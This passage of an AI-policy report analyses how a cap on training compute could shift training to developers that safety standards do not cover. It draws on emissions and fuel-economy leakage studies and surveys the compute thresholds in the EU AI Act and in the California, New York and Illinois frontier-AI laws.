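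How much of the saving leaked is less certain. In their working paper *Beneficial Leakage*, Fell and Maniloff (2015) estimated that one quarter of the apparent reduction leaked, which they called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They gave a range of one quarter to one third in the version they presented at a conference that year (Maniloff and Fell, 2015, also titled *Beneficial Leakage*).

The working paper's title, *Beneficial Leakage*, refers to a second result. The neighbouring plants emitted less per unit of electricity than the plants they replaced, so the shift lowered the two areas' combined emissions by a further 1%. Without the imports, the capped states might have had to keep more of their coal plants running. The share of generation that moves can also differ from the share of the emissions saving that is lost. Suppose coal plants under the cap generate 100 megawatt-hours less,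 which saves 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and gas plants outside replace 60 of those megawatt-hours at 0.4 tonnes each. Emissions outside rise by 24 tonnes, so moving 60% of the generation cancels only 24% of the saving.

Other studies of RGGI reach quite different answers. According to Power Magazine's *NYISO*, a study by New York's grid operator found that RGGI had not raised emissions in neighbouring states or much changed where power came from. *Prospects for Pennsylvania in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (Blumsack, Bell and colleagues, 2020) projected that if Pennsylvania joined, higher emissions elsewhere would offset 86% of the resulting cuts. Resources for the Future's *The Prospects for Pennsylvania as a RGGI Member*, also a modelling study, gave a more favourable projection, with national emissions falling. But in its scenarios, a tighter regional cap left national emissions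 slightly higher than a looser one did, because coal plants outside the region replaced some of the lost generation.

Pennsylvania sells a lot of electricity to other states, so its plants may be easier to replace from outside than those of the original members. That could explain part of the gap between 25% and 86%. The rest may come from the models' assumptions about which plants would make up the lost output. The Pennsylvania projections also cannot be checked against experience the way Fell and Maniloff's study can.

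### From new cars to used ones

A rule can cover a whole country and still leave part of the activity uncovered. Fuel-economy standards, for example, apply only to new cars. They make new cars more expensive, especially large ones, so some drivers keep an old car or buy a used one. This makes used cars more valuable, so owners repair cars they would otherwise have scrapped, and more old, inefficient cars stay on the road. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect.

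To measure displacement, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, used changes in the price of gasoline to estimate how scrapping responds to a car's value. When gasoline becomes more expensive, a used car with poor fuel economy loses value compared with an efficient one, and registration records can be used to compare how often each is scrapped. An earlier version with the same title, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2013), found that a $1 change in the price of gasoline altered the relative number of efficient and inefficient cars scrapped by 18%.

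Jacobsen and van Benthem estimated from such data an elasticity of −0.7, meaning that if used cars gain 10% in value, owners scrap about 7% fewer of them. They then used this number in a model of fuel-economy standards, where 13 to 16% of the expected fuel savings are lost because used cars are scrapped later. The response to prices is observed, but the lost savings are simulated. In the 2013 version of the paper, the upper figure was 23%.

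Even the observed part of the leakage is uncertain. In *Vehicle Lifetime and Scrappage Behavior*, Bento, Roth and Zuo used national data from 1969 to 2014 to estimate a scrappage elasticity of −0.4, which would make the leakage smaller. The Pavley simulation used −1 in its main case and −3 as an alternative, and found that a nationwide rule would lose 24 to 39% of its savings to used cars. The later estimates suggest that this range is too high. In a public comment on a federal fuel-economy rule, Jacobsen and van Benthem warned against using their result to predict the total number of cars, because they had not estimated how many people give up driving when cars become more expensive.

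AI has a rough counterpart. If a standard applies only to models trained after a certain date, companies have a reason to keep older models in service and improve them with further training. How much they would do this is unknown, and the used-car figure is a poor guide because AI models lose their appeal much faster than cars do.

### Coal closures, and the estimates side by side

The waterbed effects for national coal phase-outs under the EU's carbon market, 21% for 2020 and 53% for 2025, are calculated from the rules of the market's reserve. The calculations assume that companies save the freed permits, and they don't measure how companies behaved after a particular plant closed. That behavior would be difficult to observe because a single closure frees a small part of the permits in a market that covers most of Europe, and gas prices, the weather and the economy all affect emissions at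 the same time.

| Type of rule | Who was uncovered | Displaced share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State limits on new cars inside a national average | Buyers of new cars in other states, and used cars everywhere | 74% (first phase), 65% (second phase) | Simulation; the states withdrew the limits |
| Regional carbon cap on power plants | Power plants in neighbouring states | About 25% | Rough calculation from observed generation |
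| Pennsylvania joining that cap | Power plants elsewhere | 86% | Simulation |
| National fuel-economy standard for new cars | Used cars | 13–16% | Simulation using an observed response to prices |
| National coal closure inside the EU carbon market | Other companies in the same market | 21% (2020), 53% (2025) | Calculation from the market's rules |

The shares are not strictly comparable. The coal figures measure waterbed effects, which are broader than the displaced share. The used-car figure measures displacement that would remain even if every state had the same rule.

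Only the state car limits and the coal closures involve a binding limit that the covered and uncovered groups share, and the displacement figures for both are calculated rather than observed. The observed cases concern neighbours and used cars that no cap restricts, so their lower figures are no evidence that displacement would be low under a compute cap. They show how readily customers switch to an uncovered supplier, which is the *L* in the formula from climate economics. Under a hard cap, whether the cap binds and stays fixed matters more than *L*, as the dispute over CAFE shows.

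### What carries over to compute, and what does not

A regulator can count compute, as it can permits or gallons of fuel, so when one party uses less of a capped total, a definite amount is left for others. A limit on something vague, such as "responsible development", would leave no such amount.

Training also moves more easily than driving or electricity. A carmaker has to lower its prices to sell more large cars in Texas, and a New York utility can import only as much power as the transmission lines carry. But a developer can rent chips that another company has given up and copy its own code and data to the new site. Chips scattered over several data centres may not suit one large run, which needs thousands of closely connected chips, but they can still be used for experiments and smaller models. Displacement could therefore be faster with compute than with cars.

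Carmakers are a better guide to compute than carbon markets are, because compute has few large buyers, just as there are few large carmakers, while carbon markets include thousands of companies. In the Pavley simulation, each carmaker offsets its own saving within its own fleet, so the saving disappears without any company having to sell anything to a rival. An AI company that trains both covered and uncovered models could do the same. However, having few buyers can also limit displacement. A company with spare permits might leave them unused to keep them from a competitor, whereas a cement factory in a large carbon market gains nothing by doing this.

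New technology would probably do more good under a compute cap than it did under fuel-economy rules. A better engine counts towards the average that CAFE regulates, so carmakers can offset the gain by selling larger cars. A compute cap counts operations rather than safety, so if a covered developer invents a better way to test models and an uncovered developer adopts it, the cap doesn't loosen and the benefit remains. However, more efficient training methods would spread in the same way and let uncovered developers build more capable models with the same number of chips.

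The largest difference between emissions and compute is that every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, while the harm from a chip-hour depends on its use. If 70% of an emissions cut is displaced, 70% of the climate benefit is lost. A chip-hour counts as one unit under the cap whether it goes to a small translation model or to a system that can break into computer networks, but the expected harm is very different. RGGI is a mild example of how harm per unit can vary, since the generation that moved went to cleaner plants and total emissions fell. With compute the variation could be far larger, and displacement could either raise or lower the harm.

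## When does displaced training raise total risk?

Under a binding cap on total compute, a safety standard raises total risk if moving training to developers it doesn't cover adds more harm than the standard prevents in the training that stays covered.

### Adding up the risk

No published study appears to have calculated how displaced AI training changes total risk, so this section uses a simple accounting formula with invented numbers. The formula assumes that each unit of compute carries a fixed amount of expected harm, called its risk intensity.

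- *C* is the compute that covered developers use before the standard, and *D* is the part of it that moves to uncovered developers.
- *r* is the risk intensity of covered training before the standard, and *r′* is its lower value afterwards.
- *q* is the risk intensity of uncovered training.

After the standard, *C* − *D* units are still covered, and the risk of each has fallen by *r* − *r′*. The other *D* units have moved, and the risk of each has changed from *r* to *q*. Therefore

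change in risk = −(*r* − *r′*)(*C* − *D*) + (*q* − *r*)*D*.

Suppose covered developers use 80 units of compute and uncovered developers use 20. The standard lowers the risk intensity of covered training from 1 to 0.6, and uncovered training has a risk intensity of 2.

| Situation | Covered risk | Uncovered risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Standard, no units move | 48 | 40 | 88 |
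| Standard, 10 units move | 42 | 60 | 102 |
| Standard, 22.9 units move | 34.3 | 85.7 | 120 |
| Standard, 30 units move | 30 | 100 | 130 |

If nothing moves, the standard lowers risk by 32. Each unit that moves adds 1.4, because it would have carried a risk of 0.6 under the standard and now carries 2. The benefit is gone once 32 / 1.4, or about 22.9 units, have moved. As a fraction of covered compute, the break-even point is

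(*r* − *r′*) / (*q* − *r′*),

which is 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%, in this example. This is a fraction of all covered compute, unlike the displaced share, which can be 100% even when only a little covered compute moves.

If uncovered training is no riskier than covered training was before the standard, *q* − *r* is zero or negative, so neither term in the formula can raise total risk and the standard always helps. If uncovered training is also safer than covered training is under the standard, every unit of compute that moves to uncovered training lowers risk further.

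The more training moves, the smaller the gap in risk between uncovered and covered training has to be for the standard to do harm. In the 100-unit market example, a compliance cost of 10 moved only five of the 80 covered units. With the same *r* and *r′* as above, uncovered training would have to be seven times as risky as covered training was before the standard for those five units to cancel the benefit. If 40 of the 80 units moved, 1.4 times as risky would be enough.

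A standard is most likely to raise total risk when it burdens developers heavily but does little for safety. Suppose two standards delay covered training by the same amount, so each moves 10 units of training to unregulated compute. One lowers the risk intensity of covered training to 0.6, and total risk falls from 120 to 102. The other consists mostly of paperwork and lowers risk intensity only to 0.9, so total risk rises from 120 to 123.

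Total risk is lower if some of the freed compute goes unused, for instance because the government has set a minimum permit price. Once the standard is in force, each further unit of compute that covered developers give up removes 0.6 of risk and adds 2 times the displaced share, so total risk falls as long as the displaced share is below 30%.

### Nobody has measured these quantities

No one has measured risk intensities for AI training, but some other industries state risk per unit of activity. US aviation rules, for example, allow a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give this example and ask whether AI companies could use similar limits. They conclude that companies should not yet base decisions on such limits alone,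 because estimates of AI risk are "still highly unreliable". They also call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", which casts doubt on using a fixed risk per chip-hour.

The formula shows which assumptions imply that a standard would raise total risk, but not whether those assumptions hold for a particular standard. Suppose a tenth of covered compute would move and the standard would cut covered risk by 40%. Total risk would then rise only if uncovered training were more than 4.6 times as risky as covered training was before the standard.

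### Large runs and small ones

Risk per unit of compute probably depends on the size of the training run. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect most dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to appear first in general-purpose models that take a great deal of compute to train. If they are right, a unit of compute adds more risk in a very large run than in a small one, and a standard that covers only large runs would push training towards less dangerous uses.

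Suppose a run's risk equals the square of its size, so a run of 10 units carries a risk of 100 and a run of 2 units a risk of 4. A covered developer cuts its run from 10 units to 8, and a small uncovered developer increases its run from 2 to 4. Total risk falls from 104 to 80, even if the standard does not make a run of a given size any safer. But if the uncovered developer was already training with 10 units and now uses 12, total risk rises from 200 to 208. The standard would then have to make the covered run safer by at least 8 to offset the increase.

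Risk may also jump when training runs reach a certain size. Pilz and colleagues note that a small increase in compute sometimes greatly improves what a model can do, with three-digit addition as an early example. If a dangerous ability appeared only in runs of at least 20 units, ten freed units would add little risk if ten tiny developers took one each, but a lot if they all went to a single developer that had been training with 15. An average risk intensity for all uncovered training would hide this difference.

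Displacement would hardly affect the risk from dangerous models that need very little compute, because their developers can probably get enough under the cap whether or not a large company gives up chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 needed. They warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. The risk per FLOP of such a tool could be enormous, and a standard that applies only above a compute threshold would not cover it.

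Poor security is another reason harm may not be proportional to compute. Someone who steals a model's parameters gets its abilities without doing any of the training. In the longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) list competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A developer who publishes the parameters gives them to everyone and cannot take them back. If a standard requires covered developers to guard their models and some training moves to a developer with weak security, *q* has to include the harm that thieves could do with the model as well as harm from the developer's own use. This matters most when the uncovered developer is close to the frontier, because a thief who wants the most capable model has little reason to steal one that is years behind.

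### Reaching the same ability with less compute

Developers whose models are harmless today may use freed compute to train dangerous ones later, as training methods improve. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of such efficiency gains. The *access effect* lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the *performance effect* gives each developer a better model for the same spending. Leading developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they usually stay ahead and discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

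In their model, the amount of compute a dollar buys depends on hardware prices, and the performance that compute produces depends on the algorithms. A cap that counts FLOP would stop cheaper or faster chips from increasing total training, but better algorithms would still produce more performance per FLOP. If the cap counted chip-hours instead, faster chips would also let developers do more under it.

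Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a model that takes 80 units of compute today would take 40 in nine months and 5 in three years, the same amount that moved to uncovered developers in the 100-unit market example. The rate may be different for large language models.

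Displacement would also shorten the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous ability and its arrival elsewhere. Suppose one covered developer, the leader, uses 80 units of compute for a single run, one uncovered developer uses 20, and both have equally good algorithms. With a quarter of the leader's compute, the uncovered developer can match a given model only once the compute needed to train it has halved twice, which takes 18 months. If 10 units move, the leader has 70 and the uncovered developer 30. The leader then reaches each new ability about two months later and the uncovered developer about five months earlier, so the lag shrinks from 18 months to 11.

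Governments and companies can use that lag to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that leading developers could use their models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But they doubt that even a very good protein predictor would easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. They add that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of capability, which a standard would require them to do.

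In practice the lag may be longer than the example suggests, because leading developers keep many of their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost none of the same information about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when employees change jobs, information leaks, or other researchers find the same technique independently. A leader also loses its advantage on any task where its models can hardly improve, because efficiency gains still help the developers behind it.

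So *q* changes over time. Suppose uncovered models are still weak in the first year, with a risk intensity of 0.5, and the other numbers are unchanged. A standard that moves 30 units lowers total risk from 90 to 55. By the third year, the risk intensity of uncovered training has risen to 2, and the same standard raises total risk from 120 to 130. A government that judged the standard by its first year would think it a success. But covered training may also become more dangerous over this period as leading developers' models gain new abilities. If *r* had also doubled by the third year, from 1 to 2, and the standard still cut it by 40%, total risk would fall from 200 to 160.

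### Pollution that does more harm in some places

Economists have dealt with a similar problem in markets for air pollution. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, so they do more harm when released upwind of a city than in an empty valley, whereas the harm from carbon dioxide doesn't depend on where it is released. If a power station near a city buys nitrogen oxide permits from one in the valley, total emissions stay the same, but more people may fall ill.

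One remedy is to charge polluters more where their emissions do more damage. Fowlie and Muller (2019), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, show that this always improves welfare if the regulator knows the damages and the costs of cutting emissions. If these are uncertain, it can do worse than a market that treats all emissions alike. In their working paper of the same title, Fowlie and Muller (2013) report that varying the charge by damage would have reduced welfare in a large US trading programme, because cutting emissions seems to have cost more than expected. With a tax on emissions, charging by damage remained the better policy even when costs were a surprise, because a company can respond to unexpectedly high costs by cutting less and paying more tax.

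A regulator may not be able to easily adjust a compute cap for the danger of each training run. Pollution regulators can model how smoke travels and count the people who breathe it, but AI regulators have no comparable way to estimate the harm from a training run. Any risk weights they attached to permits would therefore start out as guesses.

Uneven damage matters less if the sources that cut back are no more or less harmful than the others. Deschenes and Weber (2025), in *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, tested this for the NOx Budget Program, which capped summer emissions of nitrogen oxides from power plants in the eastern United States between 2003 and 2008. They compared each generating unit's emissions with what they predicted it would have emitted without the market, and found that most units cut their emissions but some increased them. They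 also simulated a rule that forced every coal unit to cut by the same percentage. The rule would have cost about six times as much as the market, with similar benefits to air quality. The units that could cut cheaply were not systematically in places where emissions did more or less harm, so it made little difference to health which units cut most.

Other markets have turned out differently. The title of a 2011 article by Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn refers to "increased damages from sulfur dioxide trading in the United States".

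If a safety standard moved compute between developers regardless of how dangerous they were, uncovered training would on average be about as risky as covered training had been. By the formula above, the standard would reduce total risk however much training moved. But the movement is unlikely to be random. Regulators try to cover the most dangerous training, which makes the rest safer than average and lowers *q*. Some developers will also arrange their work to escape the standard, and those with the most dangerous plans may have the strongest reason to do so, which would raise *q*. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

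### When a standard makes another company less careful

The accounting so far assumes that a standard on one developer doesn't change how careful the others are. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how that assumption can fail when two companies build the same product in stages.

In the model, a general-purpose developer makes an AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, which they must meet to stay in business. The two companies then agree on how to share the revenue. Next, the general-purpose developer decides how safe to make the system, and the specialist can make it safer. Either company can walk away, but then both earn nothing. In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's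 cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. If the general-purpose developer brings safety to *x* and the specialist raises it to *y*, then with every price and cost factor set to 1 they earn

general-purpose developer: *y*/2 − *x*²

specialist: *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)².

Without regulation, the general-purpose developer stops at 0.25 and the specialist raises safety to 0.5. Each earns about 0.19.

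Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current safety level of 0.5. The general-purpose developer can then spend nothing on safety, because the specialist will bring the product to 0.49 alone and still earn slightly more than zero. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the general-purpose developer's earnings rise to about 0.25. Without the rule, spending nothing would not have paid, because a specialist starting from zero would have stopped at 0.25 and the product would have earned much less.

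If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety to that minimum. Below 0.375, the general-purpose developer does better by carrying on as before. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't make the product less safe than it was without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some minimum imposed only on the specialist will make the product less safe.

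Minimum safety levels for both companies can prevent this. If the general-purpose developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. An informal promise would not have achieved this, because once the general-purpose developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75. The general-purpose developer would have expected that and invested less. Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that setting both minimums slightly above the unregulated levels makes the product safer and both companies better off.

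The model does not include compute, a cap or displaced training. It also depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would provide any without regulation, so a safety minimum could not make the product less safe. This limits how well the model applies to disasters that would mostly harm people other than the customer, since companies may do little to prevent those without regulation. Standards for large training runs, like those in the EU's AI Act, fall mainly on general-purpose developers. In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a safety minimum for the general-purpose developer alone makes all three products slightly safer.

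The theoretical model is most relevant where a covered company builds on an AI model from an uncovered one. The uncovered developer may leave safety work to its covered customers, which makes its AI model more dangerous to anyone else who uses or steals it. The standard itself then raises *q* in the accounting. In the example where 10 units move and total risk falls from 120 to 102, an increase in *q* from 2 to 2.6 would bring total risk back to 120.

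## Which training at home do safety standards leave uncovered?

The main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States apply only above a set amount of training compute. Smaller models, most experiments and much of the later work that makes a model more capable fall partly or wholly outside them. These gaps exist with or without a compute cap. Under a binding cap, developers could shift compute from covered training to this uncovered work.

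### Who the laws cover

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can, for example, generate language or turn text into images. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must test it, secure it and report incidents. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, which brings the same duties, on grounds such as its number of parameters or the size of its training data.

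Developers must count all compute that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that another model produces). In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives two ways to estimate the total, based on either the hardware or the model's architecture.

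California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier developer counts as *large*, and has further duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same compute and revenue tests.

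| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | What counts as training compute | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic-risk duties | None | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work that directly updates the model | Supervision since August 2025, full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million for the heavier duties | The original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | 1 January 2026 |
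| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California | As in California | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and yearly outside audits from 1 January 2028 |

A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train falls under the EU's systemic-risk duties but is not a frontier model in any of the three states. Running nonstop at their maximum rate, 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips would take more than five weeks to reach the EU's threshold and ten times as long to reach the states'. Real training runs take considerably longer because chips rarely work at that rate.

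The revenue test leaves another gap. In all three states, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold little would escape that duty, however large its models. New York's original test, which JD Supra describes as more than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models, would have covered such a company. Lawmakers replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change matters under a compute cap because a company with few customers may still want many chips.

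Some of the gaps are deliberate. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged in the law's opening findings that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research. Illinois defines a developer as a person or nongovernmental organisation, which appears to leave out government agencies.

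### Experiments and later training

Before training a model for release, a developer runs many smaller experiments to compare algorithms, settings and data. The state laws measure compute separately for each model, so these experiments don't count towards the total for the model they help improve. The laws cover an experimental model only if it passes 10²⁶ FLOP itself.

The size of this gap depends on how a company divides its research compute between final training runs and experiments. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for capability research in a year. If 2 × 10²⁶ goes to one flagship model and the rest to a thousand experiments of 6 × 10²³ each, three quarters of the compute doesn't count toward any frontier model's total. If the proportions are reversed, only a quarter is left out. California and New York require companies to report on each new model, but the reports need not include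 this split. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, but that figure also combines final runs and experiments.

Under the state laws, a company that trains its own model further adds the new compute to the old, so the model can cross 10²⁶ FLOP long after its first release. The laws are less clear about training that starts from another company's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes its parameters, and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so neither company clearly qualifies, although a court might read the definition more broadly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)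 points out that companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers in New York.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must then meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports, from its lawyers' own observation, that institutions have quickly changed what a published model can do with far less compute than that.

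### What a FLOP total misses

Some of the compute that does count is more productive than the rest. In a 2025 post written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, the research organisation Epoch AI argues that a FLOP spent on reasoning training often adds more capability than one spent on pre-training. Reasoning training teaches a model that can already write fluently to work through a problem before answering, partly by rewarding it for good results.

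Epoch's main example compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test. o1-high, which had reasoning training, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch estimates that the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

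Epoch says it isn't certain that o1-high was built on GPT-4o, and its compute figures are guesses. o1-high also uses more compute for each answer, so the extra training can't explain the whole gain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because its base model is known. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. That is below the EU's one-third limit, so another company that had trained DeepSeek's model in the same way would not have become responsible for the result under the Commission's rule.

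A single compute total doesn't distinguish pre-training from reasoning training. Suppose developer A pre-trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and does no reasoning training, while developer B spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 8 × 10²⁴ on reasoning training. The state laws cover A's model but not B's, although B's may well be better at mathematics and programming. If A gave up some pre-training under a cap that counts every FLOP alike, and B used the freed compute for reasoning training, B could gain more capability than A lost. In the risk accounting, this would raise *q*, the risk intensity of uncovered training.

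How long this advantage will last is uncertain. Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training brings smaller gains per FLOP as developers do more of it, its returns will move closer to those of pre-training, and total compute will become a better guide to capability again. If the gains hold up, models trained with far less compute than today's thresholds could be as capable as the models lawmakers meant those thresholds to cover.

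In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student. Epoch cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the student would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states'. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the amended law has no such clause.

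Generating synthetic data can also use a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch calls an extreme case, it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The EU counts this compute, but the state definitions do not mention it. Developers also train separate *reward models*, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch notes that current rules leave out the compute for these as well.

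Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch would have regulators keep compute as a first filter. It reasons that the most capable models will probably still come from the developers that spend the most. It would add tests of what models can do, and consider rules for particular uses or for whole organisations.

### Inference and internal use

A developer can get more out of a finished model without adding to the training total by giving it more time to reason, connecting it to tools such as a web browser, or running many copies at once. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system in which hundreds of small models work in parallel. They see no reason to assume it is less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

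The state laws cover models that a company keeps for its own use, but less fully than models it releases. A developer must publish the public report only when it makes a model available to someone else. A large frontier developer must cover internal use in its safety framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has neither duty. If it keeps a model to itself, it has few duties beyond reporting critical safety incidents and not misleading anyone about catastrophic risk. But such a model could do research that makes the company's next models more capable.

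### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to large AI companies rather than to particular models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier. Once a company is covered, the rules can extend to its experiments, small models and internal use as well as its flagship model.

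Under a company-based law, regulators would no longer have to settle what counts as training compute. For example, they would not have to decide whether the repeated part of a run counts twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or whether a small model that uses a better algorithm designed by a covered model inherits the larger model's compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will answer such questions differently, so that the same model is covered in one state but not another. California, New York and Illinois have so far limited this problem by using nearly identical definitions. A company-based law could also avoid having to define a "new" model by requiring companies to report at regular intervals on any major capabilities they have discovered.

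Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal an unusually powerful training method and use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a company's models secure. Or a company might own two models that could be more dangerous together than either is alone, such as one that can act skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker one that has that knowledge.

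The state laws already partly address this gap by requiring a large frontier developer's framework to cover internal governance and theft by insiders. But a company comes under the law only if it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the framework applies only to its frontier models, so most experiments and smaller models are left out. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider combining a model-based threshold with company-wide duties, which would be a sensible intermediate step.

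One objection they discuss to their own proposal is that a company might split its research between several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this in banking and labour law by treating firms under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The state laws already add affiliates' revenue together.

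The other, harder objection is that a law covering only the largest companies will miss dangerous abilities if they spread to many smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer. They mention separate rules for firms behind the frontier, which would work only while such firms are few, and restrictions on owning powerful models, which could threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI.

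A spending threshold can also go out of date. As compute gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed FLOP threshold, but a fixed spending threshold stops covering some developers who do the same amount of training as before. A company that pays $1.2 billion for its research this year might pay $800 million for the same work two years later and no longer be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan still expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

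### Which gaps a cap would widen

Uncovered training counts as displacement only when it uses compute freed by a reduction in covered training. Suppose developer A plans a model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and developer B trains one of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP whatever A does. The state laws don't cover B's model, but no compute has moved from covered to uncovered training.

Now suppose A reduces its model to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the states' threshold. Even without a cap, uncovered training rises from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ because A's own model is no longer covered, and the 3 × 10²⁵ that A gave up goes unused. Under a binding cap, another uncovered developer could use that compute, which would bring uncovered training to 1.7 × 10²⁶. Three quarters of the increase would come from the threshold and one quarter from the cap. Anyone who compared only the totals before and after the standard would attribute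 the whole increase to the waterbed effect.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think companies may have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold, but they offer no data on whether any company does. Finding many models slightly under 10²⁶ FLOP and few slightly above would suggest that some do, but this is hard to check from public information. Ball and Ramakrishnan note, for example, that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 passed 10²⁶.

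The incentive is probably weak under current state laws, which mostly require reports, plans and, in Illinois, audits. New York's penalties for failing to publish or report go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. If a cap were added today, these laws would probably displace little compute, since they do not make developers wait or train less. The gaps would matter more under a standard that imposed long delays.

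The use of the freed compute would depend on which activities counted toward the cap. If the cap covered capability research, a company could use the freed compute for experiments, smaller models or further training of existing models. Serving customers would need no permits, so it would not compete for the freed compute unless chips were also scarce. Experiments are probably the easiest use to expand, because a company can run more of them on chips it already has, without planning another flagship model.

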